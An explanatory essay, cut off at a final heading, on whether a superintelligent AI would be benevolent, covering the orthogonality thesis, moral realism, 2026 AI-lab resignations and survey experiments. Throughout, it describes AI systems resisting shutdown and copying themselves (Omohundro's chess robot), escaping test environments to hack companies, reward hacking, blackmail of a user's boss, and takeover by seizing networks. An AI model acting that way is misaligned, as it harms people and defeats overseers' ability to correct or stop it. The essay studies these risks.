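# Would superintelligent AI be benevolent toward humans, and are humans the greater danger?

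## What is being claimed, and by whom?

A superintelligence is an artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all domains of thought, including science, strategy and social skill. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in much this way. Majid Rafizadeh, a political scientist, borrowed Bostrom's definition for a newspaper column in autumn 2026, in which he wondered whether the highest form of intelligence might be kind. *The Problem* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, uses the word almost identically, but MIRI expects such a machine to kill everyone if companies build it with today's methods. The hopeful and the fearful therefore mean the same kind of machine but disagree about how it would treat us.

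A superintelligent AI could have at least four attitudes toward people. Suppose it wants to flood a valley to generate power, and there is a town in the valley. A benevolent AI values the townspeople's welfare for its own sake, so it looks for another site or asks their permission. A tolerant AI leaves the town alone for whatever reason, perhaps because the next valley is cheaper to flood. An indifferent AI gives the townspeople's welfare no weight and considers the town only as something to clear away. A hostile AI wants the people gone and would flood the valley even if it had no use for the power.

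These four words overlap, because "tolerant" describes what the AI does and the other three describe what it wants. An indifferent AI is also tolerant as long as the town isn't in its way. How long that would last depends largely on whether instrumental convergence holds. This is the claim that agents with very different final goals tend to seek the same means, such as survival and resources.

An AI is aligned if it pursues the goals its developers or users intended, and misaligned if it doesn't. For example, a model is misaligned if a company gives it a security exercise and it breaks into an outside firm. *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), from the Washington State public-affairs broadcaster TVW, mentions actual cases of models that got out of their test environments and hacked real companies. An aligned AI isn't necessarily benevolent. An AI that faithfully helps a dictator find dissidents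 is aligned with its user but does terrible harm, which is usually called misuse. If it refused because it cared about the dissidents, it would be benevolent but misaligned with the dictator.

Takeover means that a misaligned AI gains effectively all power without human consent, for example by copying itself into data centres around the world and seizing the networks people could have used to shut it down. Disempowerment is a broader term, meaning that humans lose control over their future, whether or not they survive. This could also happen through a handover, in which humans deliberately give AI the authority to decide on war, government or the economy.

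Vie McCoy, a researcher who resigned in December 2026 from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, worried that AI might disempower humans without causing their extinction. *OpenAI Researcher Resigns, Warns Humanity Could Be Ruled by Machines* (The Intellectualist, 2026) reported that McCoy pictured people "ruled over by machines (of loving grace)" and called the worry "p(zoo) rather than p(doom)". P(doom) is slang for the probability someone gives to an AI catastrophe. In the zoo scenario, everyone may be healthy and well fed, but humans make none of the decisions that matter.

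### Two claims in one sentence

People who are relaxed about superintelligence often claim both that it would be good to us and that the real danger is other people. Carl Franzen, a technology journalist at VentureBeat, makes both claims in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026). He believes that any AI powerful enough to threaten the human race would also be intelligent enough to value our continued existence. He sees a much higher risk that some humans will train AI for destructive missions and send it against other humans. Mo Gawdat, a former Google executive, argues for a similar pair of claims.

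(Strictly, what Franzen expects falls a little short of benevolence. A farmer values the continued existence of the herd. He also has a second line of defence, which is that people would have comparably powerful AIs on their own side to fight back with.)

The first claim is that superintelligent AI, which does not yet exist, would be benevolent toward humans. The second is that humans are the greater danger. Neither implies the other, which is easiest to see from people who hold only one of them.

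Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks people overrate the risk of an AI takeover. "I think capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger," he said, as TVW reported, because AI will stand between us and most of the information we get. LeCun need not assume that a superintelligence would be kind, only that the people who control AI are a bigger problem than the AI. A sceptic writing in the magazine Persuasion reaches a similar conclusion by denying that AI systems will spontaneously develop goals of their own, since a machine without its own goals is neither benevolent nor hostile toward us. He still worries about engineered viruses, and about companies chasing profit and trying to drive each other out of business.

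Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, reject both claims. In MIRI's account, a superintelligence would very likely end up with the wrong goals, and the expected outcome is human extinction. Human recklessness plays a part, since someone has to build the system, but well-meaning builders using the same methods would get the same result, so better human behavior would not be enough. The AI would not need to be hostile, only to have the wrong goals. Franzen's argument that a superintelligence would not deliberately exterminate us addresses the fear of a hostile AI, but an indifferent one could kill people without aiming to exterminate them.

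The remaining position is that a superintelligence would be good to us, but that human failings are not the main danger. It's an odd position, and McCoy comes closest to holding it. In McCoy's zoo scenario, the machines are loving, and the problem is that they rule. But McCoy fears this outcome, which is not quite the same as predicting that superintelligence would be benevolent.

| | Human failings are the main danger | The main danger lies elsewhere |
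|---|---|---|
| **Expects superintelligence to value us** | Carl Franzen | Vie McCoy (tentatively) |
| **Doesn't expect it, or doesn't rely on it** | Yann LeCun | Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares |

In the bottom row, Yudkowsky and Soares deny that superintelligence would be benevolent, while LeCun's worry applies whether or not it would be.

### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky started out close to the opposite corner of that table. In November 1996 he announced a web page about the Singularity, the arrival of minds smarter than human ones and whatever follows (Yudkowsky, 1996). The page offered an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" Three years later, in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, he wrote that humanity's role in the cosmos is "to become or create our successors" (Yudkowsky, 1999).

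He had an argument for this. He later reconstructed it, with evident pain, in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, on the website Read the Sequences. Either life has a meaning or it has none. If it has none, every outcome has a utility (a number for how good the outcome is) of zero. Write *p* for the probability that life has a meaning, and *U(a)* for the utility of an action *a* if it does. The expected utility of the action is then

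*p · U(a) + (1 − p) · 0*

and the second term vanishes whatever you do. The ranking of your options depends on *U(a)* alone, so you may as well act as if life is meaningful. People have failed for some 2,500 years to work out what the meaning is, so the problem is probably too hard for people, and somebody should build a superintelligence to solve it. What if the superintelligence wipes us out? Then, the young Yudkowsky reasoned, either wiping us out was the right thing to do, or nothing is right and building the machine wasn't wrong.

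The older Yudkowsky finds many flaws in this argument. One is that the cancelling trick works just as well if everything has a utility of 100, so it doesn't depend on meaninglessness. The serious one is his hidden assumption that "right" names something that compels any mind that works it out, so that a machine clever enough to discover the right thing would automatically do it.

*My Childhood Death Spiral*, on Read the Sequences, describes how Eliezer Yudkowsky came to believe that superintelligence would imply "supermorality". It seemed obvious to him that ethics takes intelligence, since you couldn't explain the Prisoner's Dilemma to a chimpanzee. (In that game, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does.) When someone asked how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral, he brushed the question off.

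Some of Yudkowsky's emails survive, including one from December 1998 in which he argued with Bostrom about whether a superintelligence would be moral. "I am not at all certain that being superintelligent implies being moral," Bostrom had written, in a passage that Yudkowsky (1998) quoted in order to rebut it. Bostrom noted that some very intelligent humans are very wicked, and that recognizing what is good is different from being moved to do it. He wanted builders to put strong moral drives into the machine. Yudkowsky called this exactly the wrong answer. He argued that a machine told to place great value on human survival, with "human" defined too rigidly, might keep people alive and screaming for billions of years and forbid them to change. He thought it better to have the AI look for the correct answers and to trust it to converge on them. He admitted that he had no idea where it would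 end up if it didn't converge.

Bostrom (1998) replied the next day that a superintelligence could work out whatever moral system people have and how they mean it to apply. He still thought the builders had to give the machine its values.

The young Yudkowsky worried about badly specified goals, a concern he and his colleagues at MIRI would recognize today. But he believed then that truth-seeking would save us from the problem, and he no longer does.

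Yudkowsky also never promised that the machine would be nice. Bostrom wanted to make sure that superintelligences would be kind to humans, and Yudkowsky answered that making sure of that would be immoral. He expected the machine to do the right thing, and left it to the machine to discover whether that would include a place for humans. This isn't benevolence as defined above, though people then and since have tended to confuse doing the right thing with being benevolent toward humans.

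Yudkowsky held the claim about human failings without reservation. In March 1999 he wrote that without some transhuman intelligence very soon "we're dead meat", in a message that den Otter (1999) quoted and answered on the same mailing list. He gave humanity no more than a 30% chance of surviving. He feared a war fought with nanotechnology, which he expected before 2015, but he thought 2020 was a realistic date for an AI that could improve itself past us. In December of that year, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that whatever came after AI was probably better than "sticking with human minds until we manage to blow ourselves up". He combined the two claims into a case for building the machine quickly, so it matters whether each is true.

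Yudkowsky's doubts began in 2000 with what looked like a technicality. Some people might prefer that an AI not kill them, even if life is meaningless. He supposed that Brian Atkins, who was funding the institute that later became MIRI, was one of them. Yudkowsky says in Read the Sequences' *That Tiny Note of Discord* that he felt he owed Atkins a fallback, some morality that people could write into the AI in case it found none by itself. He then had to ask how anyone would do that, a question he had never faced in detail. He was soon working on it full time, according to *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) treated benevolence as something for engineers to design. Even then he regarded this as a precaution, and he wasn't sure that a superintelligence with pointless goals was possible.

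Yudkowsky took the last step some time after 2002, while trying to write a science-fiction story whose plot needed a physical device that forced certain outcomes to happen without thinking about them. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he describes comparing that device with human intelligence and natural selection and seeing that all three narrow the future to a small part of what is possible. He called anything that does this an optimization process. The strength of such a process is separate from the outcomes it favours, and he could no longer see why a stronger one should favour the outcomes we'd like. This is close to what philosophers now call the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. He concluded that his 1997 design would "pointlessly wipe out the human species" and turn everything within reach into generic tools,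 such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use.

The early emails and the later essays agree about where he started. The sequence after 2000 rests on his recollection, which he distrusts, and one commenter under the essay remembered the turn as coming about a year earlier. Another commenter, Roko, objected that not every mind is an optimization process, including Roko's own. He could have changed his mind in the wrong direction, but he had a specific reason for changing it. He found a gap in the argument between "it will know what is right" and "it will do what is right", and anyone who expects kindness from intelligence alone has to justify the same step.

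### How the argument reached the newspapers

Newspapers had covered these questions before, but in September 2026 people inside the leading AI companies began giving frightening answers to them in public, several within days of each other.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, 27, according to Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* (2026), resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026) reported that he had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first long stage of building a model, when it learns from enormous amounts of data. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and was staying there, then put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10% (Tom's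 Hardware, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*). Days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay asking the companies and governments to "pace" the development of the most advanced systems and let in more outside observers.

Franzen wrote his column in reply to all this and collected some of the reaction. In a poll of about 2,300 people by Blue Rose Research, 64% thought it very or somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. Blue Rose is a Democratic-aligned firm, and critics have accused it of asking leading questions about AI. The poll's chart is dated 9 September, one day after Coxon quit, so his resignation can't account for much of the result. President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson dismissed the warnings.

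More departures followed. On 3 October, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, had quit and argued in The Atlantic that AI labs should run like nuclear plants. Around the start of November, Soares said on a podcast that the chance of AI wiping us out within ten years was above 50%, and that he hadn't paid into his retirement account for about a decade. Mint quoted him in the title of its article, *‘I don't save for retirement now’*. Some sceptics, meanwhile, told TVW's viewers that talk of doomsday distracts from harms AI is already doing, and could produce rules that favour the tech giants over smaller rivals.

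Also in November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, posted that "superintelligence is arriving" and that what people did over the next year would matter greatly. An employee of a rival company had just claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help, though the claim has not yet been verified. Wang warned about losing control of self-improving AI. He also wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, published by Common Dreams, covered his post and the replies from Congress. Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence.

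By early December, the handover had become a separate dispute. Amodei had published a second essay, on what AI legislation should contain. In *AI #197*, an issue of his weekly newsletter on the field, Zvi Mowshowitz noted that people were at last discussing what to do with an aligned superintelligence. Many of them, like him, opposed giving it control of the future. He doubted that opposition would be enough, because once such a machine exists, the pressure to let it decide will be strong and every known alternative looks worse in some way. McCoy left OpenAI that month over the prospect that humanity would prosper but no longer govern itself.

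## Does greater intelligence bring better values?

Yudkowsky came to doubt that knowing what is right leads to doing it, and the orthogonality thesis is the most general reason for that doubt. Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) named the thesis and gave it its standard wording. It says that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", so that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, unlike money, which people usually want for what it buys. Under the thesis, a brilliant mind could care only about counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

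Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. He leaves out wisdom and much else that we might expect of a fully rational person. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't mind pain that will fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a pinprick on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom doesn't dispute that, but he argues that the man could still plan extremely well, and so be intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

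The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system may not have enough memory to hold complicated goals. A mind that wants to be stupid and can rewrite itself won't stay intelligent for long.

The thesis concerns which goals are possible, not how likely they are. Bostrom adds in a footnote that it doesn't imply it would be easy to give a superintelligence some chosen goal, such as respect for humans. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates two claims that people often run together. One is that high intelligence can be combined with almost any motivation, and the other is that it is about equally likely to come with any motivation at all. The first could be true even if the second is wildly false.

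So the thesis can't show by itself that superintelligence will be dangerous. It rules out only the claim that intelligence alone guarantees good values. Someone can accept it and still expect superintelligence to have good values because companies will work hard to train them in. Critics of the thesis have mostly tried to show that intelligence does guarantee good values, and they have argued for this in several ways.

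### If there are moral truths, would a superintelligence act on them?

The most ambitious argument is the one the young Yudkowsky half made. Spelled out, it runs:

1. Some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants (moral realism).
2. A superintelligence would find out which ones are true.
3. Whoever sincerely judges an act right is thereby motivated, at least somewhat, to do it (moral internalism).
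4. So a superintelligence would be motivated to do what is right.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) calls a strong version of this set of claims the "Moral Realism Tall Order". In this version, knowing the moral truth compels a sufficiently intelligent agent to act on it.

The blog essay *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* defends the view that greater intelligence brings better values. It argues that an AI capable of taking over the world would have to know mathematical and logical truths, such as those of calculus and the fact that there are no married bachelors. If it can discover these truths, which nobody can see or touch, it should be able to discover moral ones too. It would recognize that paperclips aren't worth pursuing, just as anyone thinking clearly recognizes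 that pain is no less bad on a Tuesday. The blogger gives moral realism about an 85% chance of being true and the orthogonality thesis about 50%, but still sees about an 8% chance that AI ends humanity.

(The blogger also raises the 85% to 92.5% by means of a "realist's wager". If realism is false then nothing matters, so we may as well assume that it's true. This is a close relative of the cancelling trick in Yudkowsky's early argument. A wager can at best give us a reason to act as if realism were true. It can't make realism more probable, and it won't make the machine any kinder.)

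The argument needs both moral realism and moral internalism, a combination that probably only a minority of specialists accept. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), the philosopher Leonard Dung cites a large 2020 survey of philosophers that included metaethicists, who study what moral claims are and whether they can be true. Of the metaethicists, 65% leaned toward or accepted moral realism, and 41% leaned toward or accepted moral internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, which would make the overlap smaller still. These figures don't settle whether the premises are true.

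In the main reply, Dung grants realism and even a strong form of internalism. Suppose a professor of moral philosophy writes excellent papers on why cruelty is wrong and gives her friends good advice, but feels no inclination to avoid being cruel. Philosophers call such a person an amoralist. Internalists can accept that she exists, but they deny that she is making a sincere moral judgement when she says "cruelty is wrong", because on their view the motivation is part of what makes a judgement sincere. She may mean "cruelty is what other people call wrong". A superintelligence could likewise announce that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. Dung calls this "not comforting", since internalism doesn't rule out such a machine and implies only that we shouldn't call what it was doing "moral judgement".

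The reply does not dispute any of the three premises, but it denies that the conclusion follows from them. A superintelligence could find out what morality demands, as premise 2 says, but know it only in the way the professor does, which is enough to pass any ethics exam. Premise 3 is about sincere judgements, and nothing in the argument shows that a machine with this knowledge would make any. The reply succeeds against the argument as written. Many internalists also hold a weaker view than premise 3, for instance that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal, or that they motivate unless a stronger desire wins. Bostrom had already made a similar point about AI, that a strong enough standing desire could override any motivation its beliefs produce.

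Some moral realists reply that moral reasons move any rational agent who really grasps them, and that this is a fact about reasons, however we define a judgement. On this view, a machine that knew all about cruelty and wasn't moved by it would have failed to understand something. Bostrom responds that this understanding may require a faculty that prediction and planning don't include. The blogger finds it odd that an AI could reason about everything else but not about value. Neither side has a way to check which view is right. Häggström doubts the Tall Order, but he concedes that most of his own reasoning fails if it is true. He therefore gives it some probability between zero and one, which lowers his estimate of the risk from AI without reducing it to zero.

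### Is moral reasoning part of being intelligent?

Another argument avoids the question of what makes moral claims true:

1. A superintelligence greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all domains of thought.
2. Moral reasoning is one of those domains.
3. An agent that reasons well enough about morality will come to have good goals.
4. So a superintelligence will have good goals.

The first premise is the definition, and the second is hard to dispute. Dung attacks the third. His amoral professor is a counterexample, and some psychopaths may be real-life ones, since they seem able to learn what other people consider wrong without caring about it. The orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from what an agent wants, so a superintelligence could be the best ethicist who ever lived and still not care about its own conclusions.

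An AI could reconsider its goal, as people do, and still have a reason to keep it. In a shorter piece of the same name, Dung asks us to imagine someone whose goal is for his football team to win. If he changed that goal, he might join the other side, and his team would be more likely to lose. So as long as he has the goal, he has a reason to keep it. An AI that wants only paperclips is in the same position. It can ask whether paperclips are the best thing to want, but its only standard for answering is the number of paperclips.

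Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity, and he lists exceptions. An agent might give itself a new final goal of keeping its word so that others will trade with it, or it might already want to become compassionate. Häggström gives a more extreme example, in which a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximizer and orders it to care about ecosystems. The captor threatens to destroy the maximizer and every paperclip in reach if it refuses, and promises to build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips, the size of Mount Kebnekaise in northern Sweden, if it obeys. The maximizer rewrites its goal because doing so will lead to more paperclips.

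Humans seem to change what they live for without a ransom of this kind. Dung answers that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as eating and breathing, which we never revise. This isn't very convincing, because hunger strikers feel the drive to eat but stop treating it as a goal. His better answer is that in many current AI systems, training seems to fix the goal separately from the reasoning. In reinforcement learning, developers choose a reward, and training strengthens whatever behavior earns it. A program that earns points in a video game sometimes finds an exploit and moves in circles indefinitely, collecting rewards with superhuman skill but never playing the game as its makers intended or questioning whether circling is worthwhile.

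Dung leaves open whether developers could train the full range of real-world abilities whatever reward they used. The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung discusses, suspects they couldn't. Railton suggests that learning to respond to facts and learning to respond to moral considerations depend on each other, citing the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If he's right, a system developing general intelligence would also acquire some moral sensitivity, which nobody could remove without damaging its other abilities.

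Psychopaths are thus evidence for both sides. One clever person who knows what is right and doesn't care is enough to refute the claim that intelligence guarantees better values, but not Railton's claim that it tends to produce them. Dung's distinction between knowing what is right and wanting to do it doesn't refute Railton either, because Railton is describing how the two develop together. So premise 3 is false as a law about all minds. It may still be true of how minds usually develop, though the evidence for that comes from human brains, which had a long social evolution behind them before anyone taught them anything.

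### Does the risk argument use "intelligence" in two senses?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, go on the attack instead. They reconstruct the standard case for worrying as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

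*Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* argues that the case for existential risk from AI uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. One premise is that a superintelligent machine could escape our control. That would take general intelligence, which covers everything humans can do with their minds, including thinking about which goals to pursue. The other premise is that intelligence can go with any goal. According to the paper, this is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the skill of getting whatever you happen to want. If so, the two premises are about different kinds of intelligence, and the argument is invalid.

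Häggström reports Müller and Cannon's best example, a superintelligent AI whose goal is to win at the board game Go. People who worry about AI readily suppose that it will realize that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why it couldn't also realize that killing all humans is bad, or that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. They think it is arbitrary to assume the AI can have the first kind of thought but not the second.

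Häggström replies that all intelligence is instrumental, meaning that all reasoning serves some goal. The Go machine can consider whether killing everyone is bad. It can also consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, and the more intelligent it is, the less likely it is to believe that it is. To a machine that cares only about Go, "bad" means "leads to fewer wins", so if killing everyone doesn't reduce its wins, the statement "killing everyone is bad" is false.

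Half of this argument works. To escape human control, a machine has to predict, plan and persuade, which are all instrumental abilities. A grandmaster can win at chess without asking whether chess is worth playing. Both premises can therefore use "intelligence" in the same instrumental sense, so the charge of equivocation fails.

The other half is less secure, because anyone who believes in moral truths will deny that "bad" just means "bad for my goal". Häggström knows this, which is why he goes on to discuss the Tall Order. He also admits that his answer to a question from the biologist Patrik Lindenfors is circular. Lindenfors had asked why a supremely intelligent paperclip maximizer couldn't see that ecosystems matter more and switch goals. Häggström answered that a machine that switched for that reason would never have had paperclips as its final goal. This assumes that a mind can have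 a fixed final goal of that kind, which was part of the question. Müller and Cannon's objection needs moral truths that motivate whoever discovers them, so it succeeds or fails with the argument from moral realism.

The dispute over meanings overlooks a weaker step in the standard case. The second premise is that intelligence *can* go with any goals, which implies only that the risk isn't zero. Häggström accepts this logical point, and bases his own estimate of the risk, around 10% over the next hundred years, on further reasons he gives in a book.

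He also passes on a suggestion from Stuart Armstrong, who has written in defence of the orthogonality thesis, to consider which goals an AI could settle on if its goal changes as it reflects. It could settle on almost any goal if the orthogonality thesis is right, but only on the true morality if the Tall Order is right. There could also be a moderate number of goals it might settle on, some much better for us than others, in which case the goal its builders start it with would matter a great deal.

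### Can knowledge and values be separated at all?

Francis Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, thinks that the two axes on Bostrom's graph are a convenience of mathematical decision theory with no counterpart in living things. An animal bites into a bitter berry and spits it out. The bitter taste is a value, since it marks the berry as bad, and it is also a prediction that the berry may be poisonous. Heylighen, who works at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, holds that all natural intelligence grew up this way, with knowledge and values serving the same drive to stay alive. He extends the point to large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude. His argument comes to this:

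1. In any realistic situation there are far too many possible courses of action to examine them all.
2. So an intelligent agent must ignore most of them from the start and attend to what is relevant.
3. What is relevant depends on what the agent values.
4. Language models learn what is relevant from human writing, and absorb human values along with it.
5. So the intelligence of these models doesn't come apart from human values.

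The first premise rests on the number of possibilities a problem can contain. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, which makes 30<sup>60</sup>, or roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, possible games, more than the number of particles in the universe. There are 10<sup>2000</sup> possible 500-word answers drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words. AI researchers call the difficulty of dealing with so many possibilities the frame problem. Language models get around it by going straight to plausible continuations of the text they are given. A model asked to maximize paperclip production will look for better machines and cheaper materials. Heylighen puts the probability that it proposes feeding people into the factory at zero, because nothing in human common sense suggests it.

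The argument runs into trouble after premise 3. An intelligent agent may need *some* values in order to know where to look, but it doesn't follow that it needs good ones. When a burglar and an estate agent walk through the same house, the burglar notices the window locks and the estate agent notices the light. Both see through their values, as Heylighen describes, and the burglar sees perfectly well. Chess programs beat every human alive without examining 10<sup>88</sup> games, with winning as their only goal. Heylighen could fairly answer that chess is a small, closed world, unlike markets or wars, but a large number of possibilities doesn't by itself require human values.

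The argument therefore depends on premise 4, which concerns how companies happen to build one kind of AI. Even if that premise is entirely true, it doesn't affect Bostrom's claim about possible minds. It also may not be entirely true. Heylighen assumes that published writing seldom contains plans for murder or theft, but crime novels are common and full of them, and a system that predicts people well has to be able to predict the bad ones. His own paper also describes a case that is hard to reconcile with his figure of zero. He warns that a model trying to save its user's job might find incriminating information about the user's boss and use it for blackmail. He trusts developers to prevent this with guardrails, meaning extra training to refuse such things. If models need extra training to keep them from blackmail, then learning from human text hasn't made wicked steps very improbable.

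He is right, though, that a language model learns from a great deal of human writing about what is good and bad, which the paperclip stories leave out. This means it isn't a random pick from the space of possible minds. We need experiments to find out how far this training shapes what it does.

### Are clever people kinder?

Most people who hope for a kind superintelligence base that hope on having met clever people who were nice, rather than on metaethics. Rafizadeh writes that the most intelligent people one encounters tend to be among the kindest, most generous and most peaceful. He adds that he isn't using society's usual definition of intelligence, but he doesn't give his own. If his definition includes a dislike of needless suffering, then intelligent people are kinder by definition, and a machine that outdoes everyone at physics and strategy may not be intelligent in his sense.

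The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes a historical argument for a link between intelligence and better values. As Dung reports it, very few of the great scientists of the 20th century supported Nazi Germany, with Werner Heisenberg the most striking exception. Most of the outstanding researchers quickly left Germany and Austria and spoke out against Hitler, unlike much of the population. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* quotes Aaronson as saying that the Nazis with doctorates and professorships were "mostly mediocrities" who resented first-rate colleagues such as Max Planck and David Hilbert.

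The flight of scientists from Nazi Germany is only limited evidence that greater intelligence brings better values. The regime drove Jewish professors out of their posts from 1933, so many of the scientists who left had little choice, and opposing a government that is persecuting you takes no special moral insight. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, both ardent Nazis, had each won the Nobel Prize in Physics. Aaronson remarks that Martin Heidegger is the sort of philosopher he would have expected to become a Nazi, but he says this already knowing that Heidegger did.

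Even if the pattern is real, it may not extend to AI. Aaronson argues that if you accept the orthogonality thesis in practice, you can't regard education as a way of making people better. A commenter on the blog essay gives a good answer. Most humans already care to some degree about the people around them, and knowledge helps them act on it. A child who learns that stealing causes real suffering may stop, but a psychopath who learns the same thing won't. Education improves people who already care about others, so one can believe in it wholeheartedly without expecting it to improve a machine whose only goal is to count grains of sand.

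Aaronson's more modest point still holds. The paperclip maximizer of the stories would have mastered moral philosophy to deceive us, without ever using it to question its own goal. He grants that this is possible but denies that it is "trivial". Bostrom's thesis requires only that such a machine be possible, but anyone who thinks it *likely* needs an argument about how people will build it.

People readily infer that a more intelligent agent is more moral, whether or not the inference is sound. In *Is An Intelligent Machine A Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) ran nine experiments with about 3,900 people, mostly British, recruited online. They registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance. In one experiment, 695 people read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI, which experts had supposedly rated as extremely high or very low in either intelligence or morality.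 The participants then gave their own ratings on seven-point scales. Those who read about a highly intelligent agent expected it to be more moral, whether it was Tom or OmegaAI. The difference in intelligence accounted for roughly a tenth of the variation in morality ratings.

They may have meant only that a clever AI would know more about morality, which is reasonable. Myers and Everett therefore asked separately about moral competence, such as understanding norms and predicting harm, and moral motivation, such as wanting to help people and avoid hurting them. They told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve one's goals, which is close to Bostrom's definition. In a test with 362 people, participants first rated an agent of low intelligence and then read that a breakthrough had raised its intelligence dramatically. Their ratings of moral competence rose by about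 2.4 points for both the man, Tom, and the machine, OmegaAI. Their ratings of moral motivation also rose, by about half a standard deviation for Tom and more than a full one for OmegaAI. Participants thus expected an agent that had become better at achieving its goals to care more about others, especially if it was a machine. When Myers and Everett asked another 365 people directly what such a breakthrough would change, they also predicted more moral motivation, but by about the same amount for the man and the machine.

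Participants also trusted the more intelligent AI more, but they weren't reliably less afraid of it. Across the nine studies, they sometimes saw a more intelligent AI as more dangerous, sometimes as less dangerous, and sometimes as no different.

These experiments don't establish whether the participants were wrong. Myers and Everett point out that the orthogonality thesis allows intelligence and good behavior to go together in practice, and they cite evidence that more capable models now agree better with human moral intuitions. They attribute this largely to the safety training that companies pay for. On their account, the public may be roughly right about today's AI for the wrong reason, and the belief that intelligence brings good behavior could weaken demand for the training that makes it true. The experiments used short invented stories and self-reports, so they don't show how anyone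 would treat a real system. But they give us a reason to discount the feeling that a superintelligence would surely be kind, because people have that feeling even after being told that "intelligence" means only getting what you want.

### Would the right thing be good for us?

Even if all the replies fail, and a superintelligence discovers the true morality and follows it, it might not be benevolent toward humans. In an example Häggström takes from Bostrom's later book, *Superintelligence*, the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that we should produce the greatest possible balance of pleasure over suffering. The machine would then have strong reasons to turn all the matter it could reach into "hedonium", whatever arrangement of matter yields the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are a poor arrangement by this standard, so the machine would kill us all without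 making a moral mistake.

Some people in this debate accept the consequence. Dung remarks that if our extinction were the morally good outcome, we probably ought not to resist it, and the blogger agrees that we should then be killed. This position is consistent, and the young Yudkowsky held something like it. But the argument from moral realism seemed to promise that moral truth would protect us, and this position offers only the assurance that if we die, it will be for the best. The true morality might instead forbid killing everyone, as it would if it consisted of the Ten Commandments, another of Häggström's examples, but nobody knows how to find out which it is before building the machine.

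Bostrom suggested a compromise in case hedonistic utilitarianism is true. The machine would convert a hundred billion galaxies, almost the whole accessible universe, into hedonium (matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible), but leave a small preserve, such as the Milky Way, for humans and other animals. The compromise makes sense only if the builders can decide what the machine will value. If the argument from moral realism is right, they can't, because a machine that had discovered the true morality would have no reason to respect the preserve.

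## Would an indifferent AI have reason to harm people or to leave them alone?

People who agree that a superintelligence might be indifferent to us, like Dung's professor with her ethics papers, still disagree about what it would do to us. Whether it would flood the valley with the town in it depends on how much it would gain from the flood and whether the townspeople are worth more to it alive.

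### Why very different goals might lead to the same means

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro opened *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) with a robot built only to play chess. In a passage that Clark (2026) quotes in *The Veto Variable*, Omohundro predicted that without special precautions the robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would do these things without being programmed to, because it can't win games while it is off, a copy can go on playing if someone destroys the original, and more computers let it examine more moves. Omohundro called such tendencies drives and expected them in any goal-driven system whose designers didn't explicitly counteract them.

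Bostrom turned this into a general thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. He listed five means he expected very different agents to seek: survival, keeping their goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Each raises an agent's chance of success for a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He doesn't mention humans in this reasoning. We matter to the chess robot only because we can reach its off switch and own the computers it could use.

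### How indifference could kill

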